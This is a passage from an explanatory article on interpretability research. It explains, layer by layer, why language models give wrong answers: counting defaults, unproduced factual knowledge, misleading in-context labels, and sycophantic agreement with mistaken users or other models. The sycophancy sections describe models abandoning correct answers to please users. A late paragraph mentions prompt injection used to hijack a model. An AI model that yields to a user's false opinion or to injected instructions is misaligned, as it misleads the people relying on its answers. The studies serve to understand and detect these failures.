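The next table covers the last layers of the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B in the run with ten apples. At each point, it shows which number from 1 to 19 the logit lens ranks highest, ignoring other tokens.

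| Layer | Entering the layer | After attention | After feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Through layer 12, the top token overall is not a number, so the first two rows mean little. In layer 14, the feed-forward sublayer replaces "12" with "8", which then stays first. The right answer, "10", is among the five most probable tokens from layer 14 to the end but is never the most probable.

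In the table, this sublayer replaces one wrong number with another, although Venkatesh describes it as overwriting the correct count. The lens shows "12" entering layer 14 whether the list has 7 apples or 15. Unlike in Leela's forgotten puzzles, the right answer does not lead in earlier layers. If the network encodes the right count, it does so in a form that the output stage cannot read.

Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to an override. Layer 22 of 28 writes "14", layer 24 replaces it with "10", and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 26 restores "14". With ten apples, that last change displaces the right answer. But the lens also shows "10" entering layer 26 when the list has 11 or 12 apples, so "10" may be right for ten apples only by coincidence. The same sublayer can also correct an error, as it does with seven apples, when it changes "6" to "7".

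### List length as an alternative explanation

The claim that these models encode the right count is based on a linear probe. Venkatesh used 13 prompts with 3 to 15 apples and recorded the activations at the last token of each. For every layer, Venkatesh fitted a linear regression to 12 of the prompts and used it to predict the count for the remaining one, repeating this until each prompt had served as the test. In Llama-3.2-1B, R², the share of the variation in the counts that the predictions explain, was above 0.99 from the first layer onward.

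However, each additional apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe that reads only the last token's position would predict the number of apples just as well.

The result for the embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, looks like a control because the probe failed there, with an R² of −0.17. But every prompt ends in the same token, so the embedding at that position is the same in all 13 prompts. The regression can then only predict the average of the other 12 counts. With n examples, this always gives

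R² = 1 − (n/(n−1))² = 1 − (13/12)² ≈ −0.17

The probe would have failed this way at the embedding whether later layers represent the number of apples or the length of the prompt.

A better control would vary the number of apples in lists of constant length. Venkatesh had one suitable prompt, a list of nine apples and one banana. A probe trained on the plain lists should predict 9 for this prompt if it decodes the number of apples, and 10 if it decodes the list's length. Venkatesh does not report this test.

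All five models got the banana prompt wrong when spaces separated the words. Qwen2.5-3B counts ten apples correctly but answered "10" here, a hint that it uses the length of the list. It cannot use length alone, since it answers "0" when every word is a banana and stops answering "10" when two of the ten words are bananas.

For a list of only apples, the length is enough to work out the right answer. The probe therefore shows that the network has the information it needs. It does not show that the network has computed a count or, as with the shape-counting vision transformer, that the output depends on what the probe reads.

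### Removing the block that writes the wrong number

Venkatesh then set the suspected sublayer's output to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, a second version of the experiment replaced the output with its average on lists of different words.

| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
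| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Zeroing the layer 14 sublayer in the smaller model never produces the right number. It even makes the model wrong about eight apples, the only case it otherwise answers correctly. With ten apples, the model still answers "8", so that error does not depend on the sublayer alone, and other parts of the network must also favour "8".

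The results for the larger model are more encouraging. Zeroing layer 26 leaves the answer for ten apples at "14", but replacing the sublayer's output with its average over other lists gives answers that rise with the length of the list and are never off by more than one. The model still answers "11" for ten apples. The average contains no information about how many apples are in the current list, so that information must reach the output by another route once the sublayer no longer pushes toward "14".

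The trigger for the default is also unclear. In Llama-3.2-3B, separating the copies of "apple" with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restores the right answer, and layer 26 then favours "10" over "14" instead of the reverse. None of the separators helps Llama-3.2-1B. Venkatesh gives conflicting reports for Qwen2.5-1.5B, saying both that commas fix the answer and that none of the separators does. Llama-3.2-1B gives its usual "8" when the repeated word is "cat", "the" or "X", but counts ten copies of "1" or "0" correctly.

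Llama-3.2-3B's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Across five wordings, it answered "14" once, "8" twice and correctly twice. For one of the two wordings it got right, layer 26 still pushed toward "14", though less strongly. The model therefore has no fixed response to repeated words, but most of the layer-by-layer analysis uses only one prompt per condition.

### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

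In counting, the researchers know what a correct procedure would look like. Factual questions have no such procedure, so the comparison has to be between what a model answers and what it can tell apart. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

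The result depends on how one scores the answers. *External* methods use only the model's output probabilities, while *internal* methods can use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external method.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers in their example are right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs. For Gemma-2-9B the scores were:

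| Scoring method | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | Volvo Buses and BMW Group, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe on the activations | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it had not come up. The probe beat every external method in all three models they tested. The best external method in each was asking the model to check an answer. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than that method's, but the difference ranged from 57% for Gemma to only 14% for Llama.

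For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe nevertheless ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. An answer that fails to appear in 1,000 attempts probably has a chance below 0.3% per attempt, since

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Sixteen attempts, as in the earlier example of how reasoning models train, would include such an answer at most about 5% of the time. These were short factual answers, not long chains of reasoning, but they show that a probe on a model's activations can pick out an answer that the model almost never produces.

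Better selection among sampled answers can help only when the right answer is among them. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the missing right answers to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%.

This gap differs from the one in Leela because the probe tests recognition, reading activations from a run in which the prompt already contains the candidate answer. People, too, can recognise a name they failed to recall. The right answer may not have been readable at any layer when the model had to produce it, and the study does not check whether a late layer displaced it. In the Volvo example, the model answers BMW because BMW has an engine of the same name, which is specific to that question and not a general default.

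### Why word frequency does not explain most wrong facts

A model that cannot settle on a fact might default to a common word. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this with 500 factual questions and eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They studied only the first token of each answer, which let them examine the same run that produced the error.

The right token counts as readable if, in the middle layers, it outscores up to eight other answers to the same type of question, such as other birthplaces. Depending on the model, it was readable in 23–42% of failures with the logit lens and in 27–31% with a trained probe. The same probe trained on random labels reached 10–15%, close to the 11% expected by chance with eight rivals. Some failures therefore do involve readable answers. But outscoring eight rivals is much easier than ranking first among all tokens,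 and it would not by itself count as the kind of early lead that the winning move has in Leela.

Ruscio and Thompson then split each token's final logit into two parts:

z = h̄·w + (h − h̄)·w

Here w is the token's direction in the output stage, h is the final activation for one question, and h̄ is the average final activation over all 500 questions. The first part is the same for every question, so it measures a general preference for some tokens over others. In 67–82% of failures, this preference favoured the wrong token the model chose. It was also stronger for common tokens, with a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57.

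That looks like a frequency prior. Some of the lean is expected, though, because Ruscio and Thompson compare the right token with whichever token won, and tokens that start with an advantage win more often. To test for the prior more directly by removing that advantage, they calculated the direction most associated with common tokens, removed it from the final activation, and checked whether the right token now ranked first.

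| Change to the final activation | Failures in which the right token then ranks first |
|---|---|
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7–5.4% |
| Make a random change of the same size | 0.5–2.1% |
| Set the wrong token's support to a level typical of runners-up | 2.6–7.6% |
| Set the right token's support to a level typical of correct answers | 83.0–92.2% |

The general preference for common tokens is real, but it is usually too small to explain why the right token loses. Removing the frequency direction almost never makes the right token win. For example, if the right token is 4 logits behind and 1.5 of these come from the preference, removing the preference entirely would still leave it 2.5 behind. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the frequency direction improved the right token's position by 1.07 logits more than a random change did. In Mistral-7B, the difference was 0.29.

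In Leela, steering against caution recovered most forgotten puzzles without using any knowledge of the right move. Removing the frequency direction from a language model also uses no knowledge of the answer, but it recovers very little.

The high figure in the last row is less informative than it looks, because the experimenter has to know the right token and raise its logit to a level at which tokens are normally chosen. Almost any token would usually be chosen under this treatment. Ruscio and Thompson present the result as evidence of what is sufficient for the model to output the right token, not of what caused the error.

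The test also does not rule out other defaults. A correlation of 0.50 to 0.57 means that frequency accounts for only 25–32% of the variation in the general preference, and removing one direction may not remove all of frequency's effect. A model might, for instance, favour well-known cities for reasons besides how often their names occur.

In each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18–45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly in one prompt format and failed in another. The right answer is the same in both formats, so its frequency alone cannot explain the difference. They then copied the activation entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failing one. This put the right token first in 56–89% of cases, while copying the activation from a different question did so in at most 12%. By that depth, the successful run has support for the specific fact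 that the failing run lacks. This suggests that many failures come from weak support for the right answer rather than from a strong default arriving later.

Getting the first token right often doesn't lead to the right answer, partly because different names can begin with the same token. When the researchers raised support for the correct first token during generation, the model completed the answer correctly in only 30–38% of the original failures.

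An earlier version of the study claimed that models fall into two types, one limited by weak right answers and the other by strong wrong ones. The researchers have since withdrawn that claim. Their code had applied the final normalisation step twice, so its reading of the last layer matched the model's real top token in as few as 16% of cases. They had also reported that strengthening the right token almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. They now find that it works in 90.7% of failures, though they also changed the prompts.

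### Components that favour common words

Language models contain neurons that push the output toward common words, even if these neurons explain few factual errors. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that move the output toward or away from the token frequency distribution, which is what a model would predict if it ignored the context and used only how often each token occurs. The less confident a model was, the closer its output tended to be to this distribution. Falling back on base rates makes sense when the context gives little guidance, and it doesn't necessarily displace an answer the model has already found.

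*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a later paper, suggests that this preference corresponds to a direction in the output stage that is spread over many coordinates, rather than to a single neuron. The further the final activation extends along this direction, the closer the output is to the token frequencies. A frequency neuron affects the preference by adding to or subtracting from the activation along this direction, so removing one would weaken the preference but not eliminate it.

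Models also differ in how they implement this default. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that in five of eight models, a few coordinates with extreme values favour common tokens whatever the context. The other three models also have coordinates with extreme values, but these work differently. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) reports that in the Pythia models, a small group of neurons becomes especially influential for rare words during training.

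The preference for common words also isn't limited to late layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common tokens dominate the top predictions in early layers. The study used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer. Because this correction might learn to favour common tokens, the researchers trained another lens in which the most common token had a thousand times less influence. That token still dominated the early predictions. In these models, early layers make a generic guess and later layers replace it with something that fits the context, which is the opposite of what happens in a forgotten puzzle.

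### A default that a known name switches off

A default can also protect a model from giving wrong answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the model, it declines to answer by default. Circuits that respond to known names switch this default off, as IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains, and they sometimes do so when they should not.

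A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives two examples. The name Michael Jordan activates the features for known names, which inhibit the default refusal and let the model answer. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to do the same even when the model lacks the fact needed to answer, in which case it makes up a plausible answer.

In the letter-counting models, the default answer is wrong whenever the letter occurs more than once. Claude's default is to decline, which is the right response when the model does not encode the answer, and it invents an answer to such a question when this default is overridden. Weakening the default for all questions might recover some answers that Claude encodes but does not output, but it would also produce more invented ones.

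## Right answers displaced by text in the prompt

Misleading text in the prompt can also push a model toward a wrong answer. Unlike a learned default, this effect disappears when the text is deleted, so researchers can run the same question with and without the text and copy activations between the two runs.

### False examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain several reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens inside the network when the example labels are wrong. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting texts by topic. In the main experiment, they swapped the labels consistently, so every positive review in the prompt was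 labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

After 40 examples with false labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J became about twice as likely to choose the label that the false examples implied, so it was following their pattern rather than just making more random errors.

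Measured with the logit lens, the early layers were about equally accurate whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. After the *critical layer*, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the accuracy gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

If the later layers cause the errors, removing them should improve accuracy. Halawi and colleagues tested this by removing the sublayers after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table shows average accuracy, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

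| Model and examples | Full network | All late sublayers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late feed-forward removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT2-XL, false | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, false | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |
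| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

With false examples in the prompt, stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised accuracy by 10.3 points, so the later layers must have changed at least that share of answers from right to wrong. For GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, the gain from stopping early was smaller than the standard error.

Even in GPT-J, more than half of the damage had occurred by layer 16. At that depth, its predictions were right 64.0% of the time with correct examples and 47.7% with false ones, a gap of 16.3 points compared with 28.1 in the final output. For tasks with two labels, the researchers counted an answer in this table as right if the correct label was more probable than its median over the dataset, even if that label did not rank first. This removes any constant bias toward one label, but it makes the result harder to compare with Leela's forgotten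 puzzles.

In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late feed-forward sublayers did almost nothing. This makes sense because the false labels are at earlier positions in the prompt, and only attention can bring information from there. In Leela, by contrast, the last feed-forward sublayer removes the solution in most forgotten puzzles.

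To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues looked for a variant of the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. They scored each head by

score = A_same − A_other / (L − 1)

A_same is the head's attention to the labels of examples from the same class as the new input, A_other is its attention to the labels of other examples, and L is the number of labels. In a toy task with vegetables labelled "sport", one high-scoring head processing "beet" attended to the word "sport" where it followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

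The researchers then set the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero. This narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while zeroing five random heads barely helped. They had selected the heads using only the toy task, but the result carried over to 14 other datasets. On the toy task, the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Most of the gap remained, and when only half of the examples had false labels, zeroing the heads narrowed it by just 15%.

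Whether GPT-J's final answers are mistakes depends on what the user wants. Someone who marks every positive review "negative" might be asking the model to swap the labels. To test whether the model simply learns a new naming scheme, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment dataset. The middle layers then did no better than chance, although they had beaten chance with the ordinary words. So the middle layers draw on what the labels normally mean, and the later layers increasingly follow the examples. Chess has no such ambiguity, since a queen sacrifice that forces mate is the right move however the task is interpreted.

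Stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when all the labels were correct, so false examples account for only some of the accuracy lost in the late layers.

### When every example has the same label

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models prompts in which every example had the same label. In the main task, the model sees eight examples labelled "cat", then reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and has to answer "dog" or "cat". Six models with up to 8 billion parameters were right at most 12% of the time. When the examples were split equally between the two labels, the same models were right 51–86% of the time.

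Liu acknowledges that a list in which the answer is always "cat" is fairly good evidence that the next answer is "cat" too. But the models also seem to treat the labels in the prompt as a list of permitted answers. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex", four models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that the heads Halawi and colleagues found cannot explain this result, because there was no single wrong label to copy. The order of the examples also matters, since one correct example just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the list had no effect.

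Liu concludes that the network computes the right answer and then overrides it. The main evidence is a logit-lens accuracy curve for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. After eight "cat" examples, accuracy is nearly 100% at layers 9–11 and 0% by layer 14. With balanced labels, it is also nearly 100% at layers 9–11 but then falls to 49%.

That looks like the clearest override in any of these language-model studies, but the accuracy figures cover only items whose right answer is "dog". Liu chose this measure because items about cats are trivially easy after eight "cat" examples. It has the side effect that a constant lean toward "dog" in the middle layers would look like perfect knowledge. In a made-up case, the description changes the lead of "dog" over "cat" by 1 logit in the right direction, and the lens adds 2 logits to "dog" whatever the item is:

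| | Item about a dog | Item about a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the description | +1 | −1 |
| Constant lean toward "dog" | +2 | +2 |
| Lead of "dog" over "cat" | +3 | +1 |

The lens would read "dog" both times, which gives an accuracy of 100% on items about dogs and 0% on items about cats.

Liu argues that comparing the two prompts controls for any bias in the lens, because both use the same lens and the same target word. This helps when measuring differences between the prompts, but the claim about the middle layers concerns a score that both prompts share, and a constant bias could produce that score in both. The fall to 49% with balanced labels also fits a bias that fades after layer 11. If the early 100% were genuine, the network would lose about half of its right answers even without misleading text.

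Lens readings for items about cats would help settle the matter. Liu reversed the test, using examples labelled "dog" and items about cats, but reports only the accuracy of the final output, which was again close to zero. The calibrated measure that Halawi and colleagues used would have removed a constant bias toward one answer.

Activation patching does not depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the last-position attention outputs at layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced run. Patching three layers closed 18% of the gap on average across all possible sets of three, so these three are unusually important. The effect was more spread out in Llama-3.2-1B, where patching the five most influential layers (14, 9, 15, 7 and 10) closed 89% of the gap, but the best single layer closed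 less than 7%.

These results show that attention carries the effect of the uniform labels to the position where the model answers. They do not show that the network had computed "dog" and then lost it, because the copied activations come from another run, whose examples included "dog" as a possible answer. Three of the five layers in Llama-3.2-1B come before layer 11, where the lens still shows no difference between the prompts. This fits an influence that builds up through the network better than one that arrives only at the end.

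Removing components gave a weaker result than copying them. When Liu zeroed the heads in Pythia-1B that pushed most strongly toward "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu suggests that other heads take over when these are missing.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy by adding sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. The stated answer was always wrong, yet seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise changed this rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but the models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe".

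To see where the preference changes, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and rescaled the logits of the four options at each layer:

score(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

The highest-ranked option scores 1 and the lowest 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. At around layers 16–19, the right answer began to gain in runs where the user stated no opinion, and the user's answer began to gain in runs where the user stated one. The researchers note that the model never strongly prefers the right answer once the user has stated an opinion, so despite the paper's title, the right answer was not displaced from an early lead.

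A follow-up experiment used activation patching. Copying the layer 32 activation from a run without an opinion into a run with one reduced agreement by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer, so the patch mostly transfers an answer already computed in the other run. It would work no matter where in the network the opinion had taken effect.

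Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the depth in the network at which a user's opinion takes effect. They used science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong after the user states a wrong opinion. For example, the right answer is D, helium, but the user says it is B, hydrogen. They also wrote a comparison prompt without the opinion, in which they swapped the letters of these two options so that helium became B. The model changes its answer from D to B in both prompts, first because it agrees with the user and then because B is now the correct letter.

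The researchers then copied the activation at the last position from the original run into each of the other two, one layer at a time. They measured how far this restored the original answer by

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed)

Δ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If the original answer, D, leads by 4 in the original run, trails by 2 when the opinion is added to the prompt, and leads by 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5.

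When the answer letters were swapped, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, because the last position did not yet hold any information about which letter was right and later layers could still read the letters from the prompt. When the prompt included an opinion, patching began to help at around layer 12. Some information about the opinion must have reached the last position by then, several layers before the model normally retrieves an answer.

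Chen and colleagues found separate groups of attention heads for the two steps. The *opinion heads*, in layers 0–16, matter when the user states an opinion but much less when the letters change. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads but not the right answer. The *retrieval heads*, from layer 17 onward, matter in both cases and carry whichever answer the model is about to give. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing a small number of opinion heads eliminated most of the agreement with the user and left accuracy almost unchanged when the user gave no opinion. In the other two models they tested, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

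The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same in a version with open-ended questions, and eight were again the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it ("the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars").

### Pressure from other models

Some applications pass answers between several language models, so a model can also receive the same wrong answer from several others. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. They used 400 humanities questions on which Llama assigned the right answer a probability above 80% without such pressure. Llama switched to the wrong answer in 76% of cases when the arguments appeared in the user's message and in 98% when they appeared as its own earlier replies. It switched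 in 44% of cases when a user simply insisted on the wrong answer.

Llama switched much less often when one of the three models argued for the right answer instead. It switched in 5% of cases if the arguments were in the user's message and in 25% if they appeared as its own replies.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also copied activations from runs without pressure into runs with it. Patching at layers 10–12 restored none of the right answer's lost probability, patching at layer 14 restored about 38%, and patching at any layer from 18 onward restored about 97%. The effect came through attention, and the feed-forward sublayers made no measurable contribution.

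| Study of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Change to the prompt | Method | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User's opinion | Logit lens | Around layers 16–19 |
| Chen and colleagues | User's opinion | Patching | From about layer 12 |
| Chen and colleagues | Letters exchanged, no opinion | Patching | From layer 17 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Three models agree | Patching | Layers 14–18 |

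The results from layer 18 onward show little sign of a late override. After the patch, the last position holds the right answer, and the remaining layers hardly ever displace it, even though they can still read the three models' arguments from the prompt. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, a right answer that leads after layer 13 loses its place in the last layer.

Learning to predict text is enough to make a model sycophantic. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared models from four families with their base versions, and in 10 of 12 comparisons the base version gave in at least as often. People often attribute sycophancy to later training, in which human ratings reward pleasing answers, but in some cases that training reduces it.

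### Is the truth overridden, or never retrieved?

One account of sycophancy is that the model works out the right answer and later layers replace it. The other is that the user's opinion diverts the step in which the model retrieves an answer, so the right one never reaches the position where the model answers.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends a version of the first account. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changes between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a right one, and separately between false and true statements. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a median of 67% of the top heads were the same for both contrasts. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Pandey infers that these heads signal that a statement is wrong, and that the model agrees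 with the user despite this signal.

Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, so these heads evidently reduce the model's agreement with mistaken users. They cannot have the same function as the opinion heads, since removing those lowers agreement. Chen and colleagues point out that Pandey found the shared heads by comparing right with wrong opinions, which would identify heads that respond to truthfulness rather than to the opinion itself.

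However, Gemma's accuracy at judging factual statements barely changed when Pandey zeroed the heads (from 69% to 70%). If the model relied only on these heads to judge that a statement is false, accuracy should have fallen. Pandey takes this to mean that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, which leaves open where the knowledge comes from.

The shared heads also do not show that the model detects the error when it agrees with a wrong opinion. Pandey ranked the heads by their average output over many prompts, including ones where the model did not agree. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, agreed with a wrong opinion only 3.5% of the time, so its averages come almost entirely from prompts where it did not agree. Showing that a model detects a mistake and agrees anyway would require finding the signal on the prompts where it agreed.

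Llama-3.3-70B provides good evidence that training can change the behaviour without removing the signal. Its predecessor, Llama-3.1-70B, has the same base weights and agreed 39% of the time, but the proportion of shared heads barely differs between the two. Removing the direction that separates wrong from right opinions raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one, so the newer model depends on that signal at least as much.

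When the prompt includes an opinion that names a wrong answer, the evidence fits diverted retrieval better, at least in models of around 8 billion parameters. Using the logit lens, Chen and colleagues found that all four options stay near 25% probability until layer 16. The user's answer then becomes more likely, without the right answer having led first. The logit lens misses information that is not yet in the format of an answer, but their patching results also suggest that the opinion takes effect before retrieval.

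Kumarappan and Mujoo's attempts to undo the effect of the pressure support the same conclusion. At layer 19, they used a sparse autoencoder to reset the 100 features most changed by the pressure to their normal values. The wrong answer lost 21.9 percentage points of probability, but the right answer gained only 3.5. At layer 25, subtracting the average difference in activations between runs with and without pressure took 32.5 points from the wrong answer and added 10.5 to the right one. Most of the freed probability went to the other two wrong options. If the right answer had been ready and merely outweighed, it should have gained much more, as the winning move did when steering weakened Leela's caution.

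A model that gives a wrong answer may still have computed the right one elsewhere. Chen and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the model answers correctly, the user objects and proposes a wrong answer, and the model adopts it. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were again the same. Later text cannot change activations at earlier positions, so the activations over the question and its options, which had been enough to produce the right answer, were still there when the model gave the wrong one. The user's message changed what information from them reached the last position.

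On this view, both accounts can be partly right. The gap between recognising and producing facts suggests that detecting a false statement is a different task from finding the true answer. A model could detect that Sydney is not the capital of Australia while the opinion in the prompt keeps it from retrieving Canberra.

The case closest to an override is when the user names no answer and only asks "Are you sure?" The overlap with the original ten heads falls to four. Several of the heads specific to this case carry the right answer when the model abandons it, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. The probe results alone don't establish this, because the right answer is already written in the conversation and a head might carry it for another reason. The patching results show that these heads help cause the change of answer.

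### Reasoning before answering

In all of these experiments, the model answers immediately. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares immediate answers with answers that follow written reasoning. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer that the user suggested, counting only questions it answered correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion.

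| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Reasoning helped four of these models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. It also reduced switching in GPT-3.5, the remaining model in the study.

Feng and colleagues used a tuned lens on three open models to measure the logit of the answer a model gives when the prompt contains no user opinion, minus the logit of the user's answer. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the final layer favoured the user's answer before the model had written anything. Just asking for reasoning weakened this lean. The lean can also change while the model writes, so the first pass through the network does not determine the final answer.

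Written reasoning can correct a model's first choice, as search can correct Leela's, but it can also reinforce the original error. Feng and colleagues found answers in which the model supported the user's mistake with miscalculations, invented facts or one-sided arguments.

### Restoring an earlier answer

When a middle layer favours the right answer, a simple remedy is to let the model answer from that layer. Halawi and colleagues stopped GPT-J after layer 16, which gained 10.3 points with false examples and lost 1.5 with correct ones. The trade-off can be much worse. Leela's policy from layer 13, used without search, misses many puzzles that the full network solves.

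A decoding method can also combine layers instead of choosing one. The best-known example is DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make language models more factual. It compares the final layer with an earlier one, and in its basic form scores each possible token x by

score(x) = ln p_final(x) − ln p_early(x)

The method favours tokens that gain probability in the later layers, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges there. False examples can reverse that pattern. Suppose that an early layer gives the right label 60% and the false one 40%, and the final layer gives them 30% and 70%:

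right label: ln 0.30 − ln 0.60 = −0.69

false label: ln 0.70 − ln 0.40 = +0.56

Subtracting the early layer makes the false label's lead larger. To restore the early answer, the method would have to add the early layer's score with some weight β:

score(x) = ln p_final(x) + β · ln p_early(x)

In this example the right label scores highest only if β is greater than about 2.1, so the early layer needs more than twice the weight of the final one. The same weight would also bring back an early mistake that the later layers had corrected. Neither formula accounts for whether the text in the prompt is reliable.

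A disagreement between early and late layers could still serve as a warning. In a preliminary test, Halawi and colleagues found the same late drop in accuracy with *prompt injection*, where someone inserts instructions into a model's input to make it do something the user did not ask for. They report that later work built on their results to detect such attacks.

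## Where the layer-by-layer evidence can mislead

Much of the evidence for late overrides comes from applying the logit lens to middle layers, often on inputs that the network got wrong. The lens can be inaccurate at middle layers, and a sample of only those inputs excludes every case where the late layers corrected a wrong answer from earlier layers.

### Middle layers with their own coordinates

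The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores its answer along the same directions as the last layer, but nothing in training requires this. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix.

Suppose a residual stream has two numbers, and the output stage uses the first as the logit for "Paris" and the second as the logit for "Rome". After a middle layer, the stream is (1, 2). The later layers always rotate the vector 90 degrees clockwise, which changes (x, y) to (y, −x).

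| Reading | Vector | Logit, Paris | Logit, Rome | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens at the middle layer | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | Rome |
| Final output | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | Paris |

In this network, a high second number in the middle layer means support for Paris, but the lens decodes it as support for Rome. The answer therefore seems to change from Rome to Paris, although only the storage format has changed. The readings look like an override if Rome is the right answer, or a late correction if Paris is.

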